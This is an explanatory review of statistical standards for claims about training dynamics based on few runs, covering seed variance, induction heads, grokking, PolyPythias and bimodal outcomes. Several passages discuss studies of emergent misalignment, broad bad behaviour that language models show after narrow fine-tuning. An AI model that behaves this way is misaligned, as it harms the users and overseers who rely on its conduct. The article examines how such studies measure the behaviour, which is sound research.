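# Statistical standards for claims about training dynamics based on a few runs

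## What claims about training dynamics say, and why the number of runs matters

Training dynamics is the study of how a neural network changes during training. Training starts with random values for the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) and adjusts them over many thousands of steps so that the network predicts its data better. Researchers who study this process make developmental claims, such as that an ability appears at a certain point, that one internal structure forms before another, or that the first causes the second. They often base these claims on one training run or a few. How much trust a claim deserves depends on what it asserts and on how many times researchers have trained the network from scratch.

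A single training run can show that a model learned a task suddenly, but not that other runs will learn it at the same step. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested copying by giving language models a string ending in 9, then the same string with the 9 cut off, and checking whether 9 was the model's top guess for what came next. In the run whose curve they plot, the probability of the right answer stays very small and then leaps between one checkpoint and the next. They had ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the runs at each size differed only in random seed. Those ten runs learned the task at scattered points in training, and some of the smaller models had still not learned it by the end. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten succeeded, and larger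 models tended to succeed earlier.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced the family of public models that much of this research relies on. They reported a "significant phase change" after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through. From then on, in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a question correlated with how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data. They trained three sizes that large and analysed one run of each. All three runs used the same text in the same order, so a peculiarity of the text around step 65,000 could have shown up in all of them.

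### Runs, seeds and the structures that form

A training run is one complete training of a model from a given starting point. Its seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeating an experiment here means running it again with the same code, data and settings but a different seed.

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a training run. A Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten more in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. For most of the run, researchers can therefore date a change only to within 1,000 steps.

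A transition is a change in behaviour or internal structure that is fast relative to the rest of the run. Many papers call it a phase change or phase transition, by analogy with melting ice. The best-known example involves attention heads, the components of a transformer (the design behind most current language models) that draw information from earlier tokens, or pieces of text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Mrs" came before "Dursley" earlier in a story, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears, even if the correct next word is "Potter". An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which passes to each token a record of the one before it.

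Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability as the difference in loss (prediction error, measured in nats) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats.

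Grokking is generalisation that occurs long after the model has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, where they trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect before step 1,000, but accuracy on the test half barely changed until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Baherwani and colleagues point out that the sudden learning in the copying task is different because the training loss itself drops abruptly, whereas in grokking it has already levelled off by the time the model generalises.

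### Five kinds of developmental claim

Developmental claims come in five kinds, and each generalises over a different population, meaning the full set of cases it is about.

| Kind | Example | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A network can generalise long after it has fitted its training data. | The runs in hand; one clear case is enough |
| Frequency | Most models trained with this recipe learn the task. | All seeds of the recipe |
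| Timing or order | The previous-token head forms before the induction head. | All seeds in which both form, and often other recipes too |
| Cause | Induction heads produce in-context learning. | The same runs with the supposed cause removed, added or moved |
| Prediction | The next, larger model will gain the ability at the same point. | Runs that nobody has trained yet |

The million-step curve of Power and colleagues supports an existence claim, and one run would have been enough for it. In that experiment they left out weight decay, a pressure towards small weights that speeds generalisation on these tasks, to show how late generalisation can begin. Choosing settings to bring out the effect is a poor way to estimate the usual delay, but it is a good way to show that a long delay can happen.

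Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints from one run of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and concluded that grokking still occurs when developers pretrain large language models (train them on a broad mass of text). One run is enough to show that this can happen, provided that what they measured was grokking, which is open to doubt. They grouped test questions by the step from which the model answered them correctly and consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise around that step. The evidence for grokking is therefore how long the rise lags behind the fall in loss on matching training text. The broader claim that grokking occurs in language models in general rests on this one model. Li and colleagues defend it by arguing that OLMoE's training set-up is common among other models, but they give no results from a second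 model.

Claims about frequency are often worded as plain facts about a model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which runs of the same size split into two distinct groups, one that succeeds and one that fails, depending on the seed. On such tasks, "models of this size can do it" is shorthand for the proportion of runs that succeed. Even if that proportion rises gradually with size, a researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden breakthrough at whichever size first happens to get a successful seed.

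A run that will never reach a given behaviour is also easy to confuse with one that has not reached it yet. Naomi Saphra describes such a case in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her group trained text classifiers from different seeds, and these fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. But one cluster might have been just an earlier stage of another, which would have meant only that some runs were slower. The group examined intermediate checkpoints and found that models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

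A claim about timing can cover different seeds, different training recipes, or both. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints of language models with brain scans of people watching films, and combined this with tests of the models' abilities. They inferred three transitions common to the models: one after about 1 to 10 billion training tokens, a second lasting until about 300 billion, and a third beyond that. Their main analysis used three models, with a fourth as a control, and each came from a single run. The models differ in training data and some design details, so their agreement is some evidence that the transitions occur across recipes, but it doesn't show how much the timing would change if any one model were retrained with a new seed. Only one of the models had public checkpoints from before the first billion tokens, so the start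 of the first transition can't be observed in the others.

Claims about the order of events in training are more robust than claims about their timing, because the order can be checked within each run. The copying jump happened at different points in training for different seeds, but events can still occur in the same order in every seed.

More observation does little to establish causes. Saphra writes, "Causal claims require interventions!" and draws a comparison to antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by exposing bacteria to the drug instead of waiting for a natural experiment. Olsson and colleagues intervened by altering the architecture so that even one-layer models could form induction heads, and in-context learning then appeared in these models, where it had been largely absent. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and in-context learning fell sharply.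 Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they graded it as weaker.

An intervention can be informative within a single run. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to sixteen heads from the checkpoint just after a jump, imposed them on the checkpoint just before the jump, and recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence about what the earlier checkpoint lacked, but finding out whether other seeds lack the same thing takes more runs.

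Predictions go furthest beyond the data. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers in one configuration on an artificial language. The models acquired the induction ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head gave a median warning of 975 steps. Howe turned this into a fixed rule, registered it publicly, and applied it to new runs in two altered configurations, where the forecast interval contained 10 of 10 events in one and 9 of 10 in the other. The rule then failed under a different alteration. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) multiplied the gap between warning and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size (the amount of data per step) multiplied it by 2.35. A rule that scaled the warning to the length of the wait did better, and its forecasts were correct for all five events in a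 third new configuration. All of these models were tiny, so even the improved rule is untested on much larger models, which are what people usually have in mind when they talk about prediction.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and confidence intervals

Suppose a team trains a model three times, and each time the previous-token head forms before the induction head. The existence claim is settled: this order can occur. Whether it usually occurs depends on all the seeds the team did not try, and statisticians approach that question through a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find. Here it would be that the two orders are equally likely. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the team named the order in advance, three agreeing runs have a p-value of ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125, well above the 0.05 that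 researchers conventionally ask for. (A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.)

The same three runs make it unlikely that the induction head caused the previous-token head to form, but they leave other causal questions open because the team didn't intervene in training. The team has no runs of a model ten times larger.

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for a quantity. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole study. Howe reports a rank correlation of 0.977 between the time of the warning and the time of the event, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.995. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both times put the runs in exactly the same order. The interval applies to other seeds of that one configuration. A p-value or interval does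 not by itself support conclusions about a population from which the researcher drew no runs.

### Why runs are scarce

Cost is the main reason papers rely on few runs. A second seed costs as much as the first, and at the scale of modern language models the first may use up the budget. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) compares three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Repeating runs was unaffordable, so the paper could not give significance tests or confidence intervals for the differences it found. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for training across many machines, also used one seed per configuration and spent its computing budget on tuning the settings instead.

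*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that repeated runs remain unusual even among recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paper uses three seeds for nearly every pretraining configuration, up to 3.1 billion parameters. Three seeds were enough for a useful negative result at the largest of three training budgets, where the 95% interval ruled out any gain greater than 0.0003 units of loss from one version of the constraint.

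Loss varies little between seeds, which is a reasonable defence of running one seed to compare average loss but a much weaker one for developmental claims. *SPICE* cites a related study that trained 134-million-parameter models on four seeds and found standard deviations in loss of at most 0.011, and *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* mentions preliminary results that suggest the same for well-tuned models. But loss averages over a vast number of tokens, so one ability can arrive early, late or never without visibly changing the average.

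Researchers who cannot train models themselves depend on public ones, for which even fewer runs are available. The original Pythia suite offers a single run per model size on each version of its dataset. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, but computing costs stopped them at 410 million parameters, while the suite goes up to 12 billion. They note that another group has trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model but has not made the intermediate checkpoints public. Outsiders therefore have very little evidence on whether a transition in a large model would recur under another seed, even though each Pythia run has many checkpoints.

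Developers may nonetheless have to act on such claims. If they believe that a harmless-looking habit learned early in training produces a dangerous one later, they will rely on that causal claim when choosing what to penalise. They may also believe that an ability appears in a known stretch of training and concentrate their tests there, which means using a claim about timing to predict a run still in progress. Olsson and colleagues warned that dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly, which is the reason for wanting such a schedule. But if the timing varies with the seed, a schedule copied from one earlier run may put the tests too early or too late.

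## What published papers report about seeds, tests and effect sizes

Papers on training dynamics differ in how many runs they use and in what their error bars measure. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 critique by Forde and Paganini, who faulted deep learning research for relying on anecdotes and after-the-fact explanations instead of rigorous tests.

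This section describes current practice in ten papers on training dynamics, which were chosen by topic, not at random. Eight are about how abilities or internal structures develop, and two are about a safety problem that arises in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The counts below can't show how common a practice is across the field.

Four of the papers date from 2022 to 2024 and are included for historical context. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads. Chen and colleagues studied how BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, acquires syntax. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which estimates how freely the weights can vary around their current values without raising the loss (a lower value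 means more freedom). *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies very small transformers that match images to labels.

The other six papers are from 2025 and 2026. Two of them, Howe's forecasting study and the work of Baherwani and colleagues on sudden learning, are mentioned above. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how far models that differ only in seed agree in their predictions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a mathematical proof. The two fine-tuning papers, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), study emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour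 that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

| Paper | Runs behind the main claim | What error bars, tests or repeats range over | Second measure | What the effect is compared with | Change made to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | 34 transformers of various designs | Evidence graded in words | Other token positions | Altered models | Architecture |
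| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 3 per setting | Text samples, tasks or seeds, depending on the figure | Continuous scores | Spread between seeds | Syntactic structure suppressed or promoted |
| Hoogland and colleagues, 2024 | 1 per setting; 5 in an appendix | Repeated estimates on one checkpoint | Curvature of the loss | Curves from 5 seeds | None |
| Singh and colleagues, 2024 | 1; 5 in an appendix | Nothing: single curves | Accuracy and loss | 5 seeds, mostly in words | Internal signals held fixed |
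| Fehlauer and colleagues, 2025 | 5 per model size | Not stated in the main figure | A grammar task | Differences between seeds are the result | None |
| Muşat and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated; one curve per setting | Nothing: single curves | Weights and loss | Predictions from a proof | All but three parameters removed |
| Howe, 2026 | 30 | Runs | A second forecasting rule | New runs, forecast in advance | Learning rate, batch size |
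| Baherwani and colleagues, 2026 | 10 per model size | Runs, plotted one by one | Top guess and its probability | Scatter of 10 seeds | Attention steered, in small models |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 16 pairs of model and dataset | Evaluation questions | Harmlessness and alignment scores | The pretrained model | Learning-rate schedule |
| Domingues and colleagues, 2026 | 1 per pair of model and dataset | 10 responses per open-ended prompt | Eight behaviours, two judges | Model before fine-tuning; harmless control | Harmless answers substituted |

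The number of runs in such a table applies to a paper's main claim, but not always to the rest of the paper. For example, Baherwani and colleagues tested each ability mostly with one prompt, and their detailed pictures of attention before and after a jump come from single runs.

### One main run, with more seeds in an appendix

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller model that solves regression problems. In the main text they analyse one run of each, and they caution in a caption that the stages and their interpretations are specific to those runs. Their appendix shows the loss and the learning coefficient for five seeds in each setting.

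The appendix also reports that the language model's first four stages appeared in all five seeds, and that the last stage split into two in three seeds. These curves are good evidence that the boundaries between stages recur, but weaker evidence for what each stage means, because that interpretation depends on further measurements of the main run.

Singh and colleagues also based their main figures on one set of initial weights. Their appendix summarises results from five sets and refers readers to computer notebooks for the details. They varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately, and the order made little or no difference.

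The paper's stated reason for not repeating every figure is that doing so would have added about thirty more, which is reasonable, since one run is easier to follow than five. Computing time doesn't explain the choice, because a standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so five would take about 35 minutes. But the paper's summary is less exact than the one by Hoogland and colleagues. The paper describes one result as one that "reproduces across most seeds", which could mean three or four of the five, and giving the count would have taken no more space.

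### Repeats that vary only the evaluation

The word "seed" can also refer to randomness in the measurement. Estimating the local learning coefficient means sampling many sets of weights near the model's own, and this sampling has its own seed. Hoogland and colleagues show error bars over ten sampling chains, all started from the same checkpoint. They also report that the standard deviation "over different seeds is only 4.2", which describes repeated estimates for the same trained model, though a hurried reader could mistake it for variation between training runs.

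Fine-tuning studies also often repeat the evaluation many times. Domingues and colleagues collected ten responses to each open-ended prompt, and Zhang and colleagues collected 50 or 100 per question. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, repetition makes the score of one fine-tuned model more precise, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning again with another seed would produce the same score.

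Studies of emergent misalignment typically use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, according to Domingues and colleagues, who cite work by Gupta and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,414 everyday questions with the stated aim of gaining statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists.

Their results show how strongly a p-value depends on that number. They compared each question's harmlessness score under the pretrained model with its score after fine-tuning, and tested whether the two were correlated:

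| Question set | Questions | Average correlation | Tests with p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 0.28 | 0 of 16 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 0.30 | 6 of 7 |
| Everyday questions | 1,414 | 0.30 | 3 of 5 |

The average effect is almost the same in all three sets, though a reader who saw only the last column would think it differed. Zhang and colleagues prevent this misreading by printing the correlation beside the share of significant tests. But each test treats questions as the repeated observations, so a small p-value supports a claim about other questions put to the same model, not about other training runs.

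Shaded bands that look alike can show different kinds of variation, even within one paper. The main figure in Chen and colleagues' paper plots three runs separately, with a 95% band around the loss for variation across text samples and a band around the grammar score for variation across tasks. In later figures, the bands show variation across the three seeds. The captions explain these differences.

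The main figure by Fehlauer and colleagues is harder to interpret because its caption mentions "1σ confidence intervals" (one standard deviation either way) without specifying what varies. The intervals could show variation across pairs of models or across the 4,662 tokens used to compare them. If they show variation across pairs, the ten pairs from five runs are not independent, because each run appears in four of them.

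### Averages, spreads and effect sizes

Averaging over seeds can hide how individual runs developed, which is what a developmental claim is about. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks, averaged the loss over three seeds, and did not report the spread in the caption. In these experiments, models solve the task completely under some settings and make no progress under others. If only one of the three runs succeeded, the average would be an intermediate loss that none of the runs had. Their figure for the public Pythia models avoids this problem by plotting each run as its own point and marking the runs that never learned the task.

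Chen and colleagues discouraged a model from forming syntactic attention for its first 3,000 steps, then trained it normally. After 100,000 steps its loss was 1.75, compared with 1.77 for the ordinary model. Each figure has a standard error of 0.01 over three seeds, which allows a rough check of the effect size.

A standard error describes the uncertainty of an average. The standard deviation between individual runs is √3 times as large, about 0.017 here, so the gain is slightly more than one standard deviation.

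The paper reports this gain as statistically significant under a one-sided Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. But the difference calculated from the printed figures is about 1.4 times its standard error, and with three runs on each side it would have to be about 2.1 times to be significant at the 0.05 level. Rounding could explain the mismatch, since a standard error printed as 0.01 may be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. A reader would need the six unrounded losses to check.

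A second reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues tried several stopping points for the early intervention and chose step 3,000 because it gave the lowest loss at that same moment in training. Testing the best of several options on the same figures used to pick it biases the test in its favour. They mention no correction for this in the main text, although they do report that the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

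### Studies that openly use one seed

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models once on each of thirteen datasets, for a total of 104 fine-tuned models, and report using a single seed. The breadth of the study partly makes up for this. If a dataset produces the same bad behaviour in most of the eight models, an unlucky seed is unlikely to be the cause. Breadth helps less when comparing two particular models on one dataset, because each score comes from one run.

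For twelve of the datasets, there is also a control run trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. The paper argues that any difference between the two runs cannot come from training randomness because they share a seed. This claim is too strong. Sharing a seed gives both runs the same random choices, which makes the comparison fairer, but the difference could still have been larger or smaller under another seed. Only repeating the pair with new seeds would show how much it varies.

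They tried fifteen combinations of the two cut-offs that decide whether a response counts as coherent and as misaligned, and checked whether the models kept the same order. This addresses doubts about the cut-offs, but not the doubt about seeds.

The missing seed count matters less in the paper by Muşat and colleagues. Their proof assumes that every weight starts at zero and that each training step uses the whole data distribution, so training involves no randomness. In the experiment that tests their predicted timing, the loss depends only on three parameters and the context length, so another seed would give the same curve. They also trained models on randomly drawn inputs, where chance plays a part, and for these they show one curve per setting.

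### Runs and checkpoints left out

When researchers analyse only some of their runs or checkpoints, readers need to know how they chose them. Fehlauer and colleagues had ten seeds for each model size and used the odd-numbered ones to save computation. This rule cannot favour a result unless someone looked at the runs before choosing it. Singh and colleagues used seeds 5, 6 and 7 in one experiment and explain in a footnote that these were the first three they tried, so readers need not suspect that they kept the best three of many.

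Chen and colleagues set up training for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, to keep only the period in which training was numerically stable for every seed. This doesn't affect their claims about early transitions, but their claims about lasting effects apply only up to step 300,000 and only to training that stays stable.

### Second measures and changes to training

Most of the ten papers try a second measure, though for different purposes. Olsson and colleagues say they chose the 50th and 500th tokens for their in-context learning score "somewhat arbitrarily", and report that other positions lead to the same conclusions. Chen and colleagues still saw the transitions when they replaced their pass-or-fail grammar score with continuous ones, and when they plotted progress against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

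Hoogland and colleagues compared their own measure, the learning coefficient, with the curvature of the loss. In the regression model, the curvature showed only one of the four stage boundaries they had found with the learning coefficient. They took this as a reason to prefer the learning coefficient, and their theory gives some support for that, but the result also means that the number of stages depends on the measure.

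Eight of the ten papers report deliberate changes to training, but the number of runs per change varies. Chen and colleagues trained three seeds for every altered setting, so readers can compare the effect of the change with the variation between runs. Singh and colleagues show the effect of fixing internal signals in one initialisation and report that their main result held across five. Muşat and colleagues removed all but three parameters and plotted one curve beside the original. The two curves look very similar, but without a second run of the original, readers cannot tell how similar two unaltered runs would be.

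## How much changes when only the seed changes

When researchers repeat a training run with a new seed, some features barely change and others change completely. PolyPythias (van der Wal and colleagues) provides the broadest public evidence on language models, having brought the number of Pythia runs to ten at each of five sizes. In these runs, a new seed also changes how the software packs documents into batches, so each run trains on different sequences cut from the same text.

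### Phases that recur in most runs

To compare whole runs, van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states. They allowed five states, so a run that passes through them in order makes four transitions. The table gives the average training step of each transition and its spread across seeds.

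| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million (8 runs) | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

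At the four smaller sizes, the spread never exceeds 3,500 steps in a run of 143,000. At the largest size, two of the ten runs, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy, and van der Wal and colleagues left them out of these averages. The other eight still differ widely in when they made the first three transitions. For the first transition, the spread is larger than the average. Since no run can make the transition before step 0, a few runs must have made it far later than the rest. The researchers point out the inconsistency and leave its cause open. This result is a reason not to assume that stability in small models carries over to larger ones, although one size can't establish a trend.

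In hindsight, the weight statistics of the two failing runs had departed from the usual path long before their accuracy fell. But this gave little usable warning, because the researchers needed at least the first 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

Some of the regularity may come from the training schedule rather than from learning itself. Every Pythia run raises and lowers its learning rate at the same steps. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of language changed at a speed that roughly followed this schedule. Phases that recur in ten seeds of one recipe might therefore occur at different steps if a developer changed the schedule.

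Individual structures can also form at a consistent time. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured how strongly each attention head attends to the previous token, using nine PolyPythias seeds at four of the model sizes. This attention rose sharply at around step 1,000, and a curve fitted to all the models puts the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000. The heads' location was less predictable than their timing. In the models with 14 million parameters, for example, the heads that attended most strongly to the previous token tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

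Trott's timing is accurate only to within a factor of about two, because the step number doubles between early checkpoints and Trott used very few checkpoints after step 1,000. Across training, the curves for two seeds at the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at roughly the same time will correlate strongly, so this figure is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

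Induction heads show similar stability in a separate set of models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) trained small two-layer models under six combinations of batch size and context length, with three seeds for each. The point at which induction heads formed varied little between seeds and far more between combinations. Some of the agreement between seeds may reflect coarse measurement, because checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million tokens.

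*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the parts of a small model respond to different kinds of token. The large-scale map looks much the same across four seeds. The biggest differences between seeds appear after the responses to these kinds of token have begun to separate.

### Disagreement over individual answers

Two runs can go through the same phases and still answer questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice tests and compared each seed's answers with those of seed 0, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

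κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. On two sets of science questions, it peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. If a question has four options and each model spreads its choices evenly over them, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models with almost the same accuracy would then choose different answers to more than a third of the questions.

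Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models start by choosing the same wrong default answer, not because they share knowledge, and that the models diverge once they begin to learn.

Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in what the models predict for ordinary text. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between seeds, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ. They describe four phases:

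| Steps | What happens between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Little change | Giving all tokens nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rapid convergence | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rapid divergence | Starting to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | Slow reconvergence in larger models | Improving at in-context learning |

Loss falls throughout all four phases, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models get better at predicting text even as they become less similar. This is possible because there are many ways to improve on predictions based only on word frequencies. One run may first learn which words follow a preposition, while another first learns to complete common phrases.

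The smallest models never reconverge and end training about as different from one another as they began. Convergence also depends on the word. Models with different seeds become more similar on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they are less similar at the end of training than at the start. Averaging over all words would hide this, because frequent words dominate the average.

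Fehlauer and colleagues found much the same pattern on a test of grammar. The last two phases also appeared in another family of models, for which no early checkpoints were available. They suggest that induction heads, which form as reconvergence starts, may help stabilise training, but they did not intervene to test this. They also warn that learning-rate warmup may have affected the phases.

### When a lucky seed is only lucky on the test

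Some variation between seeds looks serious but has no practical importance. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2024) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, and repeated each training set-up 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. That gap looks serious because competing methods in the field are often less than a point apart.

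Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. Runs in the top quarter on the first half averaged only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half. Their higher scores on the first half came mostly from seeds that happened to suit those particular images.

A simple model explains why. Suppose that across runs, the classifier gets image *i* wrong with probability εᵢ, and that a mistake on one image has no bearing on mistakes on others. The variance of accuracy on *n* images is then

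(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. The excess variance is attributed to real differences in quality between runs. The standard deviation of those differences is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, from the rounded figures, and Jordan's estimate is 0.033. With an unlimited supply of test images, the standard deviation between seeds would therefore be less than a quarter of the observed figure.

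For the same reason, runs can have similar average accuracy but give different answers on individual images. In one case, 36% of runs classified one test image correctly and 61% classified another correctly, and the two results were almost independent of each other. Over thousands of such images, this variation nearly cancels out in the average.

In the first version of the paper, Jordan (2023) concluded that one run per set-up is enough if every run has the same underlying quality. The argument applies to the average accuracy of finished models, and Jordan names two exceptions. Seeds differ in underlying quality when training is unstable, as in fine-tuning BERT-Large, or when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

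Developmental claims often fall under one of these exceptions, because researchers like to use unfamiliar cases to test whether a model has learned a general rule. These claims also concern models that are still learning. When Jordan trained for only 4 passes, the standard deviation on the test was 0.56 points, and an estimated 0.52 points reflected real differences in quality. These were complete short runs, not snapshots of longer ones, so they are only indirect evidence about the middle of a long run, but they suggest that seeds matter more before a model has finished learning.

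### When runs split into two groups

Changing only the seed can produce bimodal outcomes, with some runs succeeding and others failing. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest examples in small transformers trained on arithmetic. At each model size, they used 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting from one number to another. They trained the addition models on problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, one group of runs solved a large share of the longer problems and another solved almost none.

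Models needed a minimum size to succeed. On the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but every one failed at twice that length, whatever its width. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers. Above the minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a size considerably larger than that minimum.

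The same set of runs can support different conclusions. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and five model sizes differ only in how often runs succeed.

| Size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score | One run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 45% | 43.3% | 5% | 90% |
| D | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
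| E | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

The mean rises steadily, although no run at any size scores near 43%. The most common score jumps at size D, but the researcher in the last column, who trained one model of each size, would report a breakthrough at size C.

Another researcher who repeated the study with new seeds could easily get a different result. With these success rates, a study with one run per size would show exactly one jump from failure to success about 57% of the time. The jump would most often be at size D (22% of studies) or C (18%), and otherwise at B or E. In another 41% of studies, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and the researcher might look for a reason why scale had made the model worse.

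Zhao and colleagues give real examples of both kinds of curve from the counting task, where results for seed 93 jump from one size to the next and results for seed 205 improve almost in a straight line. They picked these two as the most extreme of 250 seeds, so the curves show what can happen, not what is typical. They also point out that using the same seed number at two sizes does not make the starting weights meaningfully similar, so the points on a "single-seed" curve are really unrelated draws.

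Changes in the success rate can make a trend appear to reverse. As the counting models grew wider, their mean accuracy fell and then rose, but among the runs that scored above 50%, accuracy improved steadily with width. The mean dipped because fewer runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger language models without training them from scratch. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used 80 seeds for most of the mixtures.

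- When 5% of the data came from the exam, most of the smaller models scored close to zero.
- At 10%, the smaller models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above, which is the score for random guessing. The larger models were consistently around or above 25%.
- Above 20%, all 80 of the smaller models were around or above 25%.

A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model isn't producing valid answers. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned the answer format, and much less what it knew. All 80 models shared every layer below the replaced ones, so the experiment can't show how much 80 fully separate runs would differ. It does show that pretrained models of this size can have bimodal outcomes. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the exam answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of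 a single group (p < 0.001). Loss on the training data, by contrast, formed one smooth group.

The average can also change abruptly. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a rule that simply moves the first auxiliary verb. As they increased the share of other sentences that favoured the correct rule, mean accuracy across 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80% at a share of 10%. The runs still split between the two rules, but the fraction that learned the correct one rose abruptly.

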